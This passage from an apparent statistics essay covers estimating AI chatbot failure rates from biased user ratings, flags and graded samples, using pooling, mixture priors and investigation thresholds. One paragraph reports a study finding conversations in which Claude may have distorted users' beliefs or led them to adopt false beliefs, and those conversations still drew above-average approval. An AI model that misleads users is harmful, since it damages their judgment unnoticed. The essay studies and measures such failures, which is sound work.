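The company could not have used cross-validation to choose between the informed and topic-weighted models, because both predicted the observed ratings about equally well. Their estimates of quality nevertheless differed by 18 points.

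The wide intervals also make it hard to find bad topics. Morandi and Viswanathan suggest an alert for any topic whose estimated quality is below 70% and whose interval is narrower than 10 points. Intervals for single topics are on average at least as wide as the interval for the total, so the informed model would rarely trigger an alert. The topic-weighted model could trigger alerts for good topics with many complaints.

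All these estimates exclude nearly half of the answers. The researchers dropped those answers because the clustering software could not assign them to a dense enough group. They argue that the estimate for a tiny topic would depend almost entirely on the prior. This is true, but a company that did the same would have no estimate for its most unusual conversations, some of which could belong to dangerous cells.

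### Where knowledge of response rates could come from

A company can get the number of thumbs-up and thumbs-down per conversation from its own records, but to turn these into response rates, it needs to know what share of answers were good. Morandi and Viswanathan suggest assuming that about half were. In their example, 5% of conversations get a thumbs-up and 10% get a thumbs-down. If half the answers are good, users rate 10% of good answers and 20% of bad ones, so $\kappa$ is 2.

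Putting these figures back into the formula gives $(5/10) \times 2 = 1$, or a quality of 50%. Any pair of figures would give the same result, because the calibration assumes that half the answers are good. Morandi and Viswanathan reply that their priors are wide enough to allow for a true quality anywhere from 30% to 70%. This makes the interval more likely to contain the true quality, but the interval is still centred on the assumed 50%. If the company then kept the priors fixed, as Morandi and Viswanathan recommend, and users' habits stayed the same, later ratings could show whether quality had risen or fallen, but not its actual level.

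Morandi and Viswanathan also cite industry surveys in which negative ratings outnumber positive ones by 1.5 to 6 times. Ratings of Anthropic's chatbot Claude, however, are mostly positive. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) sampled 563,612 rated interactions from October 2024 to November 2025, and 79.8% had a thumbs-up. If happy and unhappy users were equally likely to respond, about 80% of the answers were good. If unhappy users were 2.5 times as likely to respond ($\kappa = 2.5$), the figure is 91%. If happy users were four times as likely to respond, it is 50%.

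The share of Claude ratings that were thumbs-up rose from 76% to 84% between October 2024 and October 2025. The answers could have improved, or the mix of users giving ratings could have changed, as the mix of respondents did in the Xbox poll after the first presidential debate.

The balance of positive and negative feedback also depends on how users express themselves. Nam and colleagues used a language model to classify the tone of developers' follow-up messages. About 7% were negative and 1% positive, probably because users have to complain to get a better answer but gain nothing by saying thanks. This method produced 13 times as many signals as the thumbs ratings, but the messages were equally self-selected.

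Grading a random sample of conversations is a more reliable way to estimate $\kappa$. If 80% of the answers in the sample were good, and users had left 240 thumbs-up and 360 thumbs-down, $\kappa$ would be 6. The company could then use ratings to track quality between graded samples.

### A biased sample of real ratings

Kawano and colleagues used the PRISM ratings to test what happens when an analyst treats a self-selected sample as random. They sampled chosen responses at 0.54 times the rate of rejected ones, which made the sample about as biased as a typical online opt-in survey panel.

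The estimates of satisfaction stayed too low even as the sample grew. The 95% intervals, which had been reliable under random sampling, contained the true averages much less than 95% of the time.

A rough calculation shows that a larger sample makes the intervals less likely to contain the truth. If people chose 40% of the responses, this sampling would lower the average rating by about 3.7 points. With 10% of all responses, the direct estimate for a cell has a typical random error of 2.5 points, and an interval around the biased estimate would contain the truth about 68% of the time. With 20% of responses, the random error falls to 1.7 points but the bias stays the same, so the interval would contain the truth only about 41% of the time.

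The general formula for the error of an unweighted average is

$$\bar y_{\text{sample}} - \bar y_{\text{population}} = \rho\,\sqrt{\frac{1-f}{f}}\;\sigma,$$

where $f$ is the fraction of the population in the sample, $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the ratings, and $\rho$ is the correlation between a response's rating and whether it is in the sample. In the test with 5% of responses, $\rho$ was only about 0.03 in size. Setting the square of this error equal to $\sigma^2/n$, the variance of a random sample of $n$, gives $n \approx 60$. About 3,400 ratings with this slight bias were therefore no more accurate for the overall average than 60 ratings drawn at random.

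Correcting the estimates with an automatic grader, as in prediction-powered inference, would have recovered only about 0.7 of the missing 3.7 points. The sample had too few chosen responses, which users rated about 28 points above the rejected ones. The grader scored them only about 5 points higher, so its scores would barely reflect the shortage.

### Grading a random sample of traffic

Kawano and colleagues conclude that evaluators should give every conversation a known chance of selection for grading, because they cannot confirm any model of who responds from the ratings alone. Morandi and Viswanathan prefer to model who responds, which needs no graders and takes under a minute of computing.

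A small random sample of graded conversations is enough to estimate overall quality. In the main simulated test, the informed model used about 1,700 ratings and had a typical error of 5.3 points over the 50 repetitions. Correctly grading about 40 randomly chosen conversations would give the same typical error. Grading 360 would give a 95% interval of about 5 points either way.

Rare failures require a much larger sample. To estimate a failure rate of 0.1% to within a fifth of its value, a company would need to grade about 96,000 random conversations. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes work on this scale at the image-sharing site Pinterest, which estimates every day the share of views that go to content that breaks a given policy. A language model labels 10,000 to 100,000 items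 per policy, at about 5% of the cost of human reviewers.

Pinterest also samples more efficiently by making an item's chance of selection proportional to its number of views multiplied by a risk score from the site's safety software. The estimate weights each item in inverse proportion to that chance, so a bad risk score makes the estimate noisier but doesn't bias it. With this sampling method, violating items were 6 to 11 times as common in the sample as they were with selection by views alone.

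With rare failures, mistakes by the grader can swamp the estimate. Suppose 0.1% of items break a policy, and the grader catches 90% of them but also wrongly labels 0.1% of harmless items. The measured rate would be 0.19%, nearly twice the true one. An evaluator who knows both error rates can correct for this:

$$\text{true rate} = \frac{\text{measured rate} - \text{false positive rate}}{\text{detection rate} - \text{false positive rate}}.$$

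Measuring a false positive rate of 0.1% takes a lot of human work, since checking 10,000 harmless items by hand would turn up only about ten false positives. Pinterest sends a random part of each day's sample to human reviewers so that the measured error rates apply to the items people see.

A chatbot company's user conversations are private, and the company may not keep them for long. Sharma and colleagues used rated conversations to study trends because Anthropic keeps ordinary ones for only a limited time. An outside grader also can't always tell whether an answer solved the user's problem. The company could ask a random sample of users, but many would not reply, and those who did would again be self-selected.

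A grader can look for harm that the user did not notice. Sharma and colleagues used an automatic classifier to find conversations in which Claude might have distorted a user's beliefs, moral judgments or actions. These conversations received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average, as did those in which users seemed to have adopted false beliefs because of Claude. A perfect model of response rates would not correct for this, because it would still estimate how many users were satisfied.

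### When users report only failures

Incident reports and user flags contain even less information than thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings because, like reports of drug reactions, they leave out the successes. The expected number of flags is the number of conversations multiplied by the failure rate and by the share of failures that users report. If 100,000 conversations produce 50 flags, the failure rate could be 0.1% with half of all failures reported, or 5% with one in a hundred reported. For incidents collected from news stories or the public, even the number of conversations may be unknown.

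Reporting also varies with the kind of harm. Dobi and colleagues point out that some users do not report harmful content because they were looking for it. Someone who asks a chatbot for help with a crime is unlikely to complain when it complies. At Pinterest, the measured prevalence of violating content correlated only weakly with confirmed user reports.

A cell with a high failure rate can look safe because its users rarely report failures. Children may not recognise bad medical advice, and people may not find the report button if its label is in a language they can't read. If such a cell has many conversations and few reports, a pooled model will estimate a low failure rate with little uncertainty. Weaker shrinkage would not help, because the cell's own data are misleading.

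Flags are still useful for deciding where to look. Suppose users flag 1,000 of a million conversations, and reviewers find real failures in 300 of them. The reviewers also grade a random sample of 20,000 unflagged conversations and find 20 failures. Each conversation in the sample represents about 50 unflagged ones, so about 1,000 failures went unflagged. The overall failure rate is therefore about 0.13%, compared with 0.03% if only the flagged failures are counted.

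## A worked example: AI failures by user group, task and language

*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports failures for each combination of language and type of harm. In the months up to February 2025, government AI safety institutes from Singapore, Japan, Kenya and several other countries jointly tested two open-weight models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, in ten languages. Of the 699 prompts, 251 tried to trick the model into ignoring its instructions (prompt injection), 148 concerned privacy, and 100 each concerned violent crime, non-violent crime and intellectual property.

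Ten languages and five types of harm make 50 cells. Where the institutes translated the full set of prompts, each cell has 100 to 251 of them. Most published results are percentages, but the Japanese team's chapter has enough detail to recover some counts. The institutes did not reveal which model was which.

| Language and type of harm | Prompts | Failures, model 1 | Failures, model 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
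| English, prompt injection | 251 | 66 | 58 |
| Japanese, prompt injection | 251 | 160 | 83 |
| Japanese, the other four harms | 400 | 81 | 30 |

Both models were generally a little safer in English than in the other languages, and were weakest against prompt injection in most languages. But some cells broke this pattern. On privacy, both models did worse in English than in several other languages, by up to 8 percentage points for one model and 14 for the other. In French, both models withstood more than 90% of the attacks using one injection technique but only about 20% of those using another. The 251 injection prompts cover 16 techniques, or about 16 prompts each, so this large difference is based on very few responses.

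Adding four user groups, such as minors and health workers, would turn the 50 cells into 200. The same 6,990 prompts would then provide at most 35 per cell.

Newer grids are even sparser. *AIR-BENCH Live* (Naphade, 2026) divides harms into 335 categories and tests them in four languages, with two prompts in each of the 1,340 cells. It gives scores by category and by language, but not for their combinations. Two of the 14 models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, had perfect scores because their providers' filters blocked all 2,680 prompts. No failures in 2,680 responses is strong evidence that a model's overall failure rate on such prompts is below about 0.1%. But each cell has only two responses, and two safe responses are consistent with a failure rate as high as 78%, which would still produce that result 5% of the time.

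*A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) reports that a small model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, produced no unsafe responses to 75 English prompts and 35 unsafe responses to 375 prompts in five other languages. For one set of Yoruba prompts, six of 25 responses were unsafe, a failure rate of 24%. An automatic grader labelled these responses, and no Yoruba speaker checked them. Even if the labels are right, a 95% interval for the rate runs from about 9% to 45%.

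Many of these prompts are written to provoke failures, so the failure rates are high. In *IndicSafe* (2026), a test of ten models in 12 South Asian languages, 18.7% of 60,000 responses were unsafe. Most users are not trying to provoke a failure, so rates in ordinary conversations should be far lower. At a rate of 0.1%, a cell with 35 responses would usually contain no failures.

### One dangerous cell among 200

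In a hypothetical example, a company divides its chatbot's conversations into 200 cells, one for each combination of ten languages, five kinds of task and four user groups. Reviewers grade 50 randomly chosen conversations from each cell, or 10,000 in total. The true failure rate is 2% in one cell, minors asking for medical advice in Swahili, and 0.1% in each of the others.

The company uses partial pooling with a Beta(1, 999) prior, which describes how failure rates vary between cells before the company looks at any one cell's data. Its mean is 1/(1 + 999), or 0.1%. It has the same effect on an estimate as 1,000 earlier conversations with one failure. After $k$ failures in $n$ conversations, the estimate is

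$$\hat\theta = \frac{1+k}{1000+n}.$$

With 50 conversations, the dangerous cell has a 36% chance of no failures (0.98⁵⁰), which gives an estimate of 1/1,050, or 0.095%, below the average for all cells. It has a 37% chance of exactly one failure (50 × 0.02 × 0.98⁴⁹), which gives an estimate of 2/1,050, or 0.19%, less than a tenth of the cell's true rate of 2%.

The direct estimates are no better. A cell with one failure in 50 has a direct estimate of 2%, which is the true rate for the dangerous cell. But each ordinary cell has a 4.9% chance of at least one failure (1 − 0.999⁵⁰), so about ten of the 199 will have one too. For those ten, 2% is 20 times the true rate. If the dangerous cell has one failure, the counts don't distinguish it from those ten.

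Reporting the exceedance probability doesn't solve the problem. After one failure, the cell's rate has a Beta(2, 1,048) distribution. The chance that it exceeds 1% equals the chance of at most one success in 1,049 trials that each succeed 1% of the time:

$$0.99^{1049} + 1049 \times 0.01 \times 0.99^{1048} = 0.000026 + 0.000280 = 0.0003.$$

That is about 0.03%, although the cell's true rate is twice the limit. The upper end of the 95% interval, about 0.5%, is also far too low. All these summaries come from the same distribution, and the prior gives dangerous cells almost no probability. Under the prior, the chance that a cell's rate exceeds 2% is 0.98⁹⁹⁹, or about one in 580 million.

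The overall failure rate would not reveal the error either. If the dangerous cell has 0.1% of the traffic, it contributes 0.1% × 2% = 0.002 percentage points to the overall rate, which is then 0.1019%, compared with 0.1% if the cell were ordinary. The company would need to grade about 11 million random conversations for that difference to equal two standard errors. Yet if the service handles a million conversations a day, the cell has 1,000 of them and about 20 failures every day.

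A random sample of 10,000 conversations from all traffic would include only about ten from this cell, and those ten would include no failures 82% of the time. The company gets 50 only because it samples the cell more heavily, which it later corrects for through poststratification.

### A prior that allows for dangerous cells

The company could instead use a mixture prior, like the one for drug reports. It could give 99.5% weight to Beta(1, 999) and 0.5% to Beta(1, 49), which has a mean of 2%. The 0.5% weight corresponds to one dangerous cell in 200.

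Suppose reviewers find three failures in 50 conversations. For a Beta(1, $b$) component, the probability of exactly three is

$$\frac{b \times 50 \times 49 \times 48}{(b+50)(b+49)(b+48)(b+47)}.$$

This is 0.0098% for the ordinary component ($b = 999$) and 6.4% for the dangerous one ($b = 49$). Multiplying by the prior weights gives 0.995 × 0.0098% = 0.0097% and 0.005 × 6.4% = 0.032%. The probability that the cell belongs to the dangerous component is therefore 0.032/(0.032 + 0.0097), or 77%.

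The cell's estimated rate is 4/1,050, or 0.38%, if it is ordinary and 4/100, or 4%, if it is dangerous. Weighting these rates by 23% and 77% gives an estimate of 3.2%, whereas the original prior gives 0.38%. The table repeats the calculation for smaller counts.

| Failures in 50 | Chance of this count in the dangerous cell | Estimate, Beta(1, 999) | Probability above 1%, Beta(1, 999) | Estimate, mixture | Probability above 1%, mixture |
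| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 36% | 0.095% | 0.003% | 0.098% | 0.1% |
| 1 | 37% | 0.19% | 0.03% | 0.24% | 2% |
| 2 | 19% | 0.29% | 0.2% | 0.91% | 22% |
| 3 | 6% | 0.38% | 0.7% | 3.2% | 75% |

The mixture barely changes the estimates for cells with no failures or one, which is sensible because nearly all such cells are ordinary. It lets the estimate rise quickly when a cell has several failures. However, the dangerous cell has only an 8% chance of three or more failures in 50 conversations. In 74% of samples it has none or one, and the mixture also gives it a fairly ordinary estimate.

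The estimate also depends on the 0.5% weight. With three failures, a weight of 0.1% would lower the estimate from 3.2% to 1.8%, and a weight of 2% would raise it to 3.7%. The company could hardly estimate this weight from its own sample, since a single dangerous cell usually affects the counts so little. It would have to use experience from earlier systems or larger tests.

### Finding the worst group in clinical trials

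Medical statisticians use a similar prior when they look for groups of patients who respond differently to a drug. The horseshoe prior gives each regression coefficient its own width:

$$\beta_k \sim N(0,\ \tau^2\lambda_k^2), \qquad \lambda_k \sim \text{half-Cauchy}(0,1).$$

The half-Cauchy distribution produces mostly moderate values and occasionally very large ones. Wolbers, Vázquez Rabuñal and colleagues (2024) explain in *Using shrinkage methods to estimate treatment effects in overlapping subgroups* that the resulting prior has a tall spike at zero and fat tails. It shrinks most coefficients almost to zero but leaves strong effects nearly unchanged.

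Wolbers, Pedrera Gómez and colleagues compare this prior with others in *Unified implementation and comparison of Bayesian shrinkage methods for treatment effect estimation* (2026). In one version, half of the coefficients lie within 0.02 of zero and 5% lie more than 0.68 away, 34 times as far. Under a normal distribution, the ratio would be only about three.

Wolbers and colleagues simulated two kinds of trial in which a drug worked for patients overall but had little or no effect in one group. In each of 1,000 simulated trials, they checked whether that group had the worst estimate.

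| Simulated trial | Found without shrinkage | Found with shrinkage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 patients in 25 overlapping groups | 51% | 63–67% |
| 500 patients in 15 overlapping groups | 70% | 77–90% |

Shrinkage helps here, as in the radon survey, because it pulls back the estimates for small groups that rank at the extreme by chance. In the second trial, some of the gain came from adjusting for other patient characteristics. Methods that pooled one characteristic at a time found the group 77% to 79% of the time without this adjustment and 87% to 89% with it.

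The methods that were better at finding the group also understated how unusual it was. In the first trial, the drug had no effect in the affected group, but the shrunken estimates of the reduction in risk of relapse or death averaged 9% to 21%, depending on the method. The 95% intervals for that group contained the true value in only 73% to 93% of trials.

In a real lymphoma trial, shrinkage reversed the direction of the estimated treatment effect for low-risk patients. The direct estimate was a hazard ratio of 1.17, or a 17% higher rate of relapse or death with the new treatment. The shrunken estimates ranged from 0.68 to 0.89, all indicating a benefit. The direct estimate's interval ran from 0.63 to 2.19, so the data were consistent with either benefit or harm. A reader who saw only the shrunken estimates would not know that these patients' own results suggested harm.

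The horseshoe prior's fat tails made a modest difference. In the first trial, models that pooled all 25 groups found the affected group 65% of the time with the horseshoe prior and 62% with a normal prior.

These results provide little evidence about rare failures. The affected group in the first trial had about 300 patients, many of whom relapsed or died, whereas the dangerous chatbot cell averages one failure. Wolbers and colleagues expect their conclusions to hold for yes-or-no outcomes but did not simulate such outcomes.

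In the chatbot example, shrinkage could not improve the ranking. Every cell has 50 conversations and the same prior, so a cell with more failures always gets a higher estimate. The dangerous cell has more failures than every other cell in only about 22% of samples. Shrinkage could improve the ranking if the cells differed in size.

### Interactions

A regression on language, task and user group can share information between cells more selectively than a single prior for all cells. But without interactions, it assumes each attribute multiplies the odds of failure by the same factor, whatever the other attributes are. When failures are rare, this is almost the same as multiplying the failure rate by that factor.

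On average, the company's sample contains 10.95 failures in 10,000 conversations, a rate of 0.1095%. This includes 1.95 failures in 1,000 Swahili conversations, 2.95 in 2,000 about medical advice and 3.45 in 2,500 with minors. With these average counts, an additive model without shrinkage would estimate the dangerous cell's rate as

$$0.1095\% \times \frac{0.195}{0.1095} \times \frac{0.1475}{0.1095} \times \frac{0.138}{0.1095} = 0.33\%.$$

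This is three times the overall rate but only a sixth of the cell's true rate. As with the young rural voters, the model would spread part of the excess over other cells that share an attribute with the dangerous one.

Including every interaction would let the model represent the dangerous cell exactly, but it would add 183 coefficients, and the sample contains only about 11 failures. Partial pooling would shrink nearly all of these coefficients to zero, including the one for the dangerous cell.

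Wolbers and colleagues suggest leaving an interaction unshrunk when there is a strong reason to expect it. The company might do this for minors asking for medical advice. That interaction would draw on ten cells with 500 conversations, but they contain an average of only 1.45 failures. The estimate would be very noisy, and it would apply to all ten languages even though the problem exists only in Swahili.

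### Predictors of danger

The company may have information about a cell beyond its few graded conversations. For instance, an automatic classifier could assign a risk score to every conversation in the cell. Kawano and colleagues found that predictors of this kind produced most of the benefit of pooling in their tests.

Suppose the company's predictor identifies 20 cells, including the dangerous one, and supports giving them a Beta(1, 99) prior, which has a mean of 1%. One failure in 50 conversations then gives an estimate of 2/150, or 1.3%, and a 56% probability that the rate exceeds 1%. Even with no failures, the estimate is 0.67% and the probability is 22%. This is the only remedy so far that makes the dangerous cell stand out when it has no observed failures.

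The other 19 cells are harmless, and most of them will also have an estimate of 0.67%, almost seven times their true rate. This overestimate is acceptable if its only consequence is more grading.

A predictor can also be unreliable in the cells where the company needs it most. In the joint test by government institutes, human reviewers found 81 of one model's Japanese responses unacceptable, and an automatic grader accepted 40 of them. For the other model, it accepted 19 of 30. Vij and colleagues report that the grader disagreed with human reviewers on 18.9% of Japanese responses and 15.0% of Telugu ones, but on 5% or less in four of the ten languages. If a grader misses more failures in some languages than in others, its scores will make a model look safer in those languages than it is.

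Kawano and colleagues call it an open question when a model's estimates for cells with no graded conversations are reliable.

### Constrained Bayes estimates

Ginestet (2011), in *Bayesian Decision-theoretic Methods for Parameter Ensembles with Application to Epidemiology*, discusses a correction for attenuation that the statistician Thomas Louis proposed in 1984 and Malay Ghosh developed in 1992. Constrained Bayes estimates have the same average as the pooled estimates but spread further apart, so that their variance matches the model's estimate of the true variance between cells:

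$$\hat\theta_j^{\,\text{CB}} = m + a\,(\hat\theta_j - m), \qquad a = \sqrt{1 + \frac{V}{S^2}}.$$

Here $m$ is the average of the pooled estimates, $S^2$ is their variance, and $V$ is the average posterior variance of a single cell's rate.

Suppose the dangerous cell and ten ordinary cells each have one failure, and the other 189 cells have none. Under the Beta(1, 999) prior, the average estimate is 0.1005% and the estimates have a standard deviation of 0.0217 percentage points. The typical uncertainty about one cell is 0.0977 points. The multiplier is therefore

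$$a = \sqrt{1 + (0.0977/0.0217)^2} = 4.6.$$

The estimate for each cell with one failure rises from 0.19% to 0.1005% + 4.6 × 0.09% = 0.52%. This is still only a quarter of the dangerous cell's true rate, but five times the true rate of the ten ordinary cells. The estimate for cells with no failures falls from 0.095% to 0.076%. If the dangerous cell had been among them, the correction would have made it look even safer.

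This correction leaves the cells in the same order, as does the unwinding that pollsters apply to constituency estimates. Pollsters take the missing spread from past elections, but this correction takes it from the model's own uncertainty, so an unrealistic prior still limits how far apart the estimates can be. The correction is more useful for showing how much failure rates vary between cells than for finding the cell with the highest rate.

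### Deciding which cells to investigate

The company does not need an accurate estimate for every cell if its aim is to choose which ones to investigate. Ginestet describes a loss function that weights missed dangers and false alarms differently. If missing a dangerous cell is $R$ times as bad as a false alarm, the company should investigate whenever the exceedance probability is above

$$\frac{1}{1+R}.$$

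Suppose the company considers a miss 100 times as bad as an unnecessary investigation. The probability threshold for investigating a cell is then 1/101, or about 1%. With the mixture prior, one failure in 50 gives a 2% probability that the failure rate exceeds 1%, so the company would investigate every cell with at least one failure. It would catch the dangerous cell in 64% of samples, but would also investigate about ten ordinary cells. With the 95% threshold common in drug safety, it would not investigate a cell even after three failures.

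With the Beta(1, 999) prior, the company would not investigate the cell under the same rule even after three failures, because the exceedance probability is only 0.7%. The company could change the rule to trigger an investigation after one failure by treating a miss as more than about 3,300 times as bad as a false alarm. But that ratio would compensate for a bad prior instead of reflecting how much worse a miss actually is.

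A lower threshold also can't single out a dangerous cell that has no observed failures. Under the mixture prior, that cell has the same 0.1% exceedance probability as the roughly 189 ordinary cells with no failures, so a threshold low enough to flag it would flag every cell.

Ginestet applied these rules to data on drug-resistant infections (MRSA) in UK hospitals. Comparing a standard point estimate with the limit put more hospitals in the high-risk group than did the rule that works best when both errors are equally serious. So an analyst who shrinks the estimates and then compares them with a limit may make different decisions from one who weighs the two errors directly.

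### Publishing the counts

The company could publish each cell's numbers of failures and graded conversations beside its estimate. A reader who sees "1 of 50" beside "0.19%" can tell that most of the estimate comes from other cells, and is less likely to mistake it for a measured failure rate. The counts also let readers repeat the calculation with a different prior. Wolbers and colleagues similarly recommend that medical papers show shrunken estimates next to the standard ones.

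Raw counts can mislead too. About ten harmless cells in the company's sample would have one failure in 50, an apparent rate of 2%, and a journalist might report them as the most dangerous uses of the chatbot. Publishing the intervals with the counts would help, since the 95% interval for one failure in 50 runs from about 0.05% to 11%. Publishing very small cells also raises a privacy problem if readers could identify the people in them.

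### Grading more conversations

More data from the suspect cells would distinguish one dangerous cell from ten unlucky ones. Suppose the company grades another 200 random conversations in each cell that had at least one failure. On average, this means grading about 2,100 conversations across about ten cells, a fifth as many as in the original sample. The chance of at least two new failures is 91% in the dangerous cell and 1.7% in an ordinary cell.

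The two rounds together would catch the dangerous cell about 58% of the time (0.64 × 0.91) and raise fewer than 0.2 false alarms on average. If the company instead spread the same 2,100 conversations evenly across the cells, each would get only about ten more, and the chance of three or more failures in the dangerous cell would rise from 8% to 12%.

In 36% of samples, the first round finds no failures in the dangerous cell, so the follow-up misses it too. The company could reduce this risk by also grading random conversations from cells with high predicted failure rates or many user complaints.

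To rule out a failure rate of 1% or more in a cell with 95% confidence, reviewers would need to grade 299 conversations and find no failures. Doing this in all 200 cells would take 59,800 conversations, six times the original sample. Even then, finding no failures would not rule out a rate below 1% that is still several times the average.

The company could spread this work over time. Kawano and colleagues note that Pinterest combines several weeks of data when it measures rare violations. If reviewers graded 50 conversations per cell each week, they would have 300 from the dangerous cell after six weeks, with an average of six failures and a 0.2% chance of seeing none. Six failures in 300 would give an estimate of 1.6% under the mixture prior and 0.54% under Beta(1, 999). At 20 failures a day, about 840 conversations in the cell would have failed during those six weeks.
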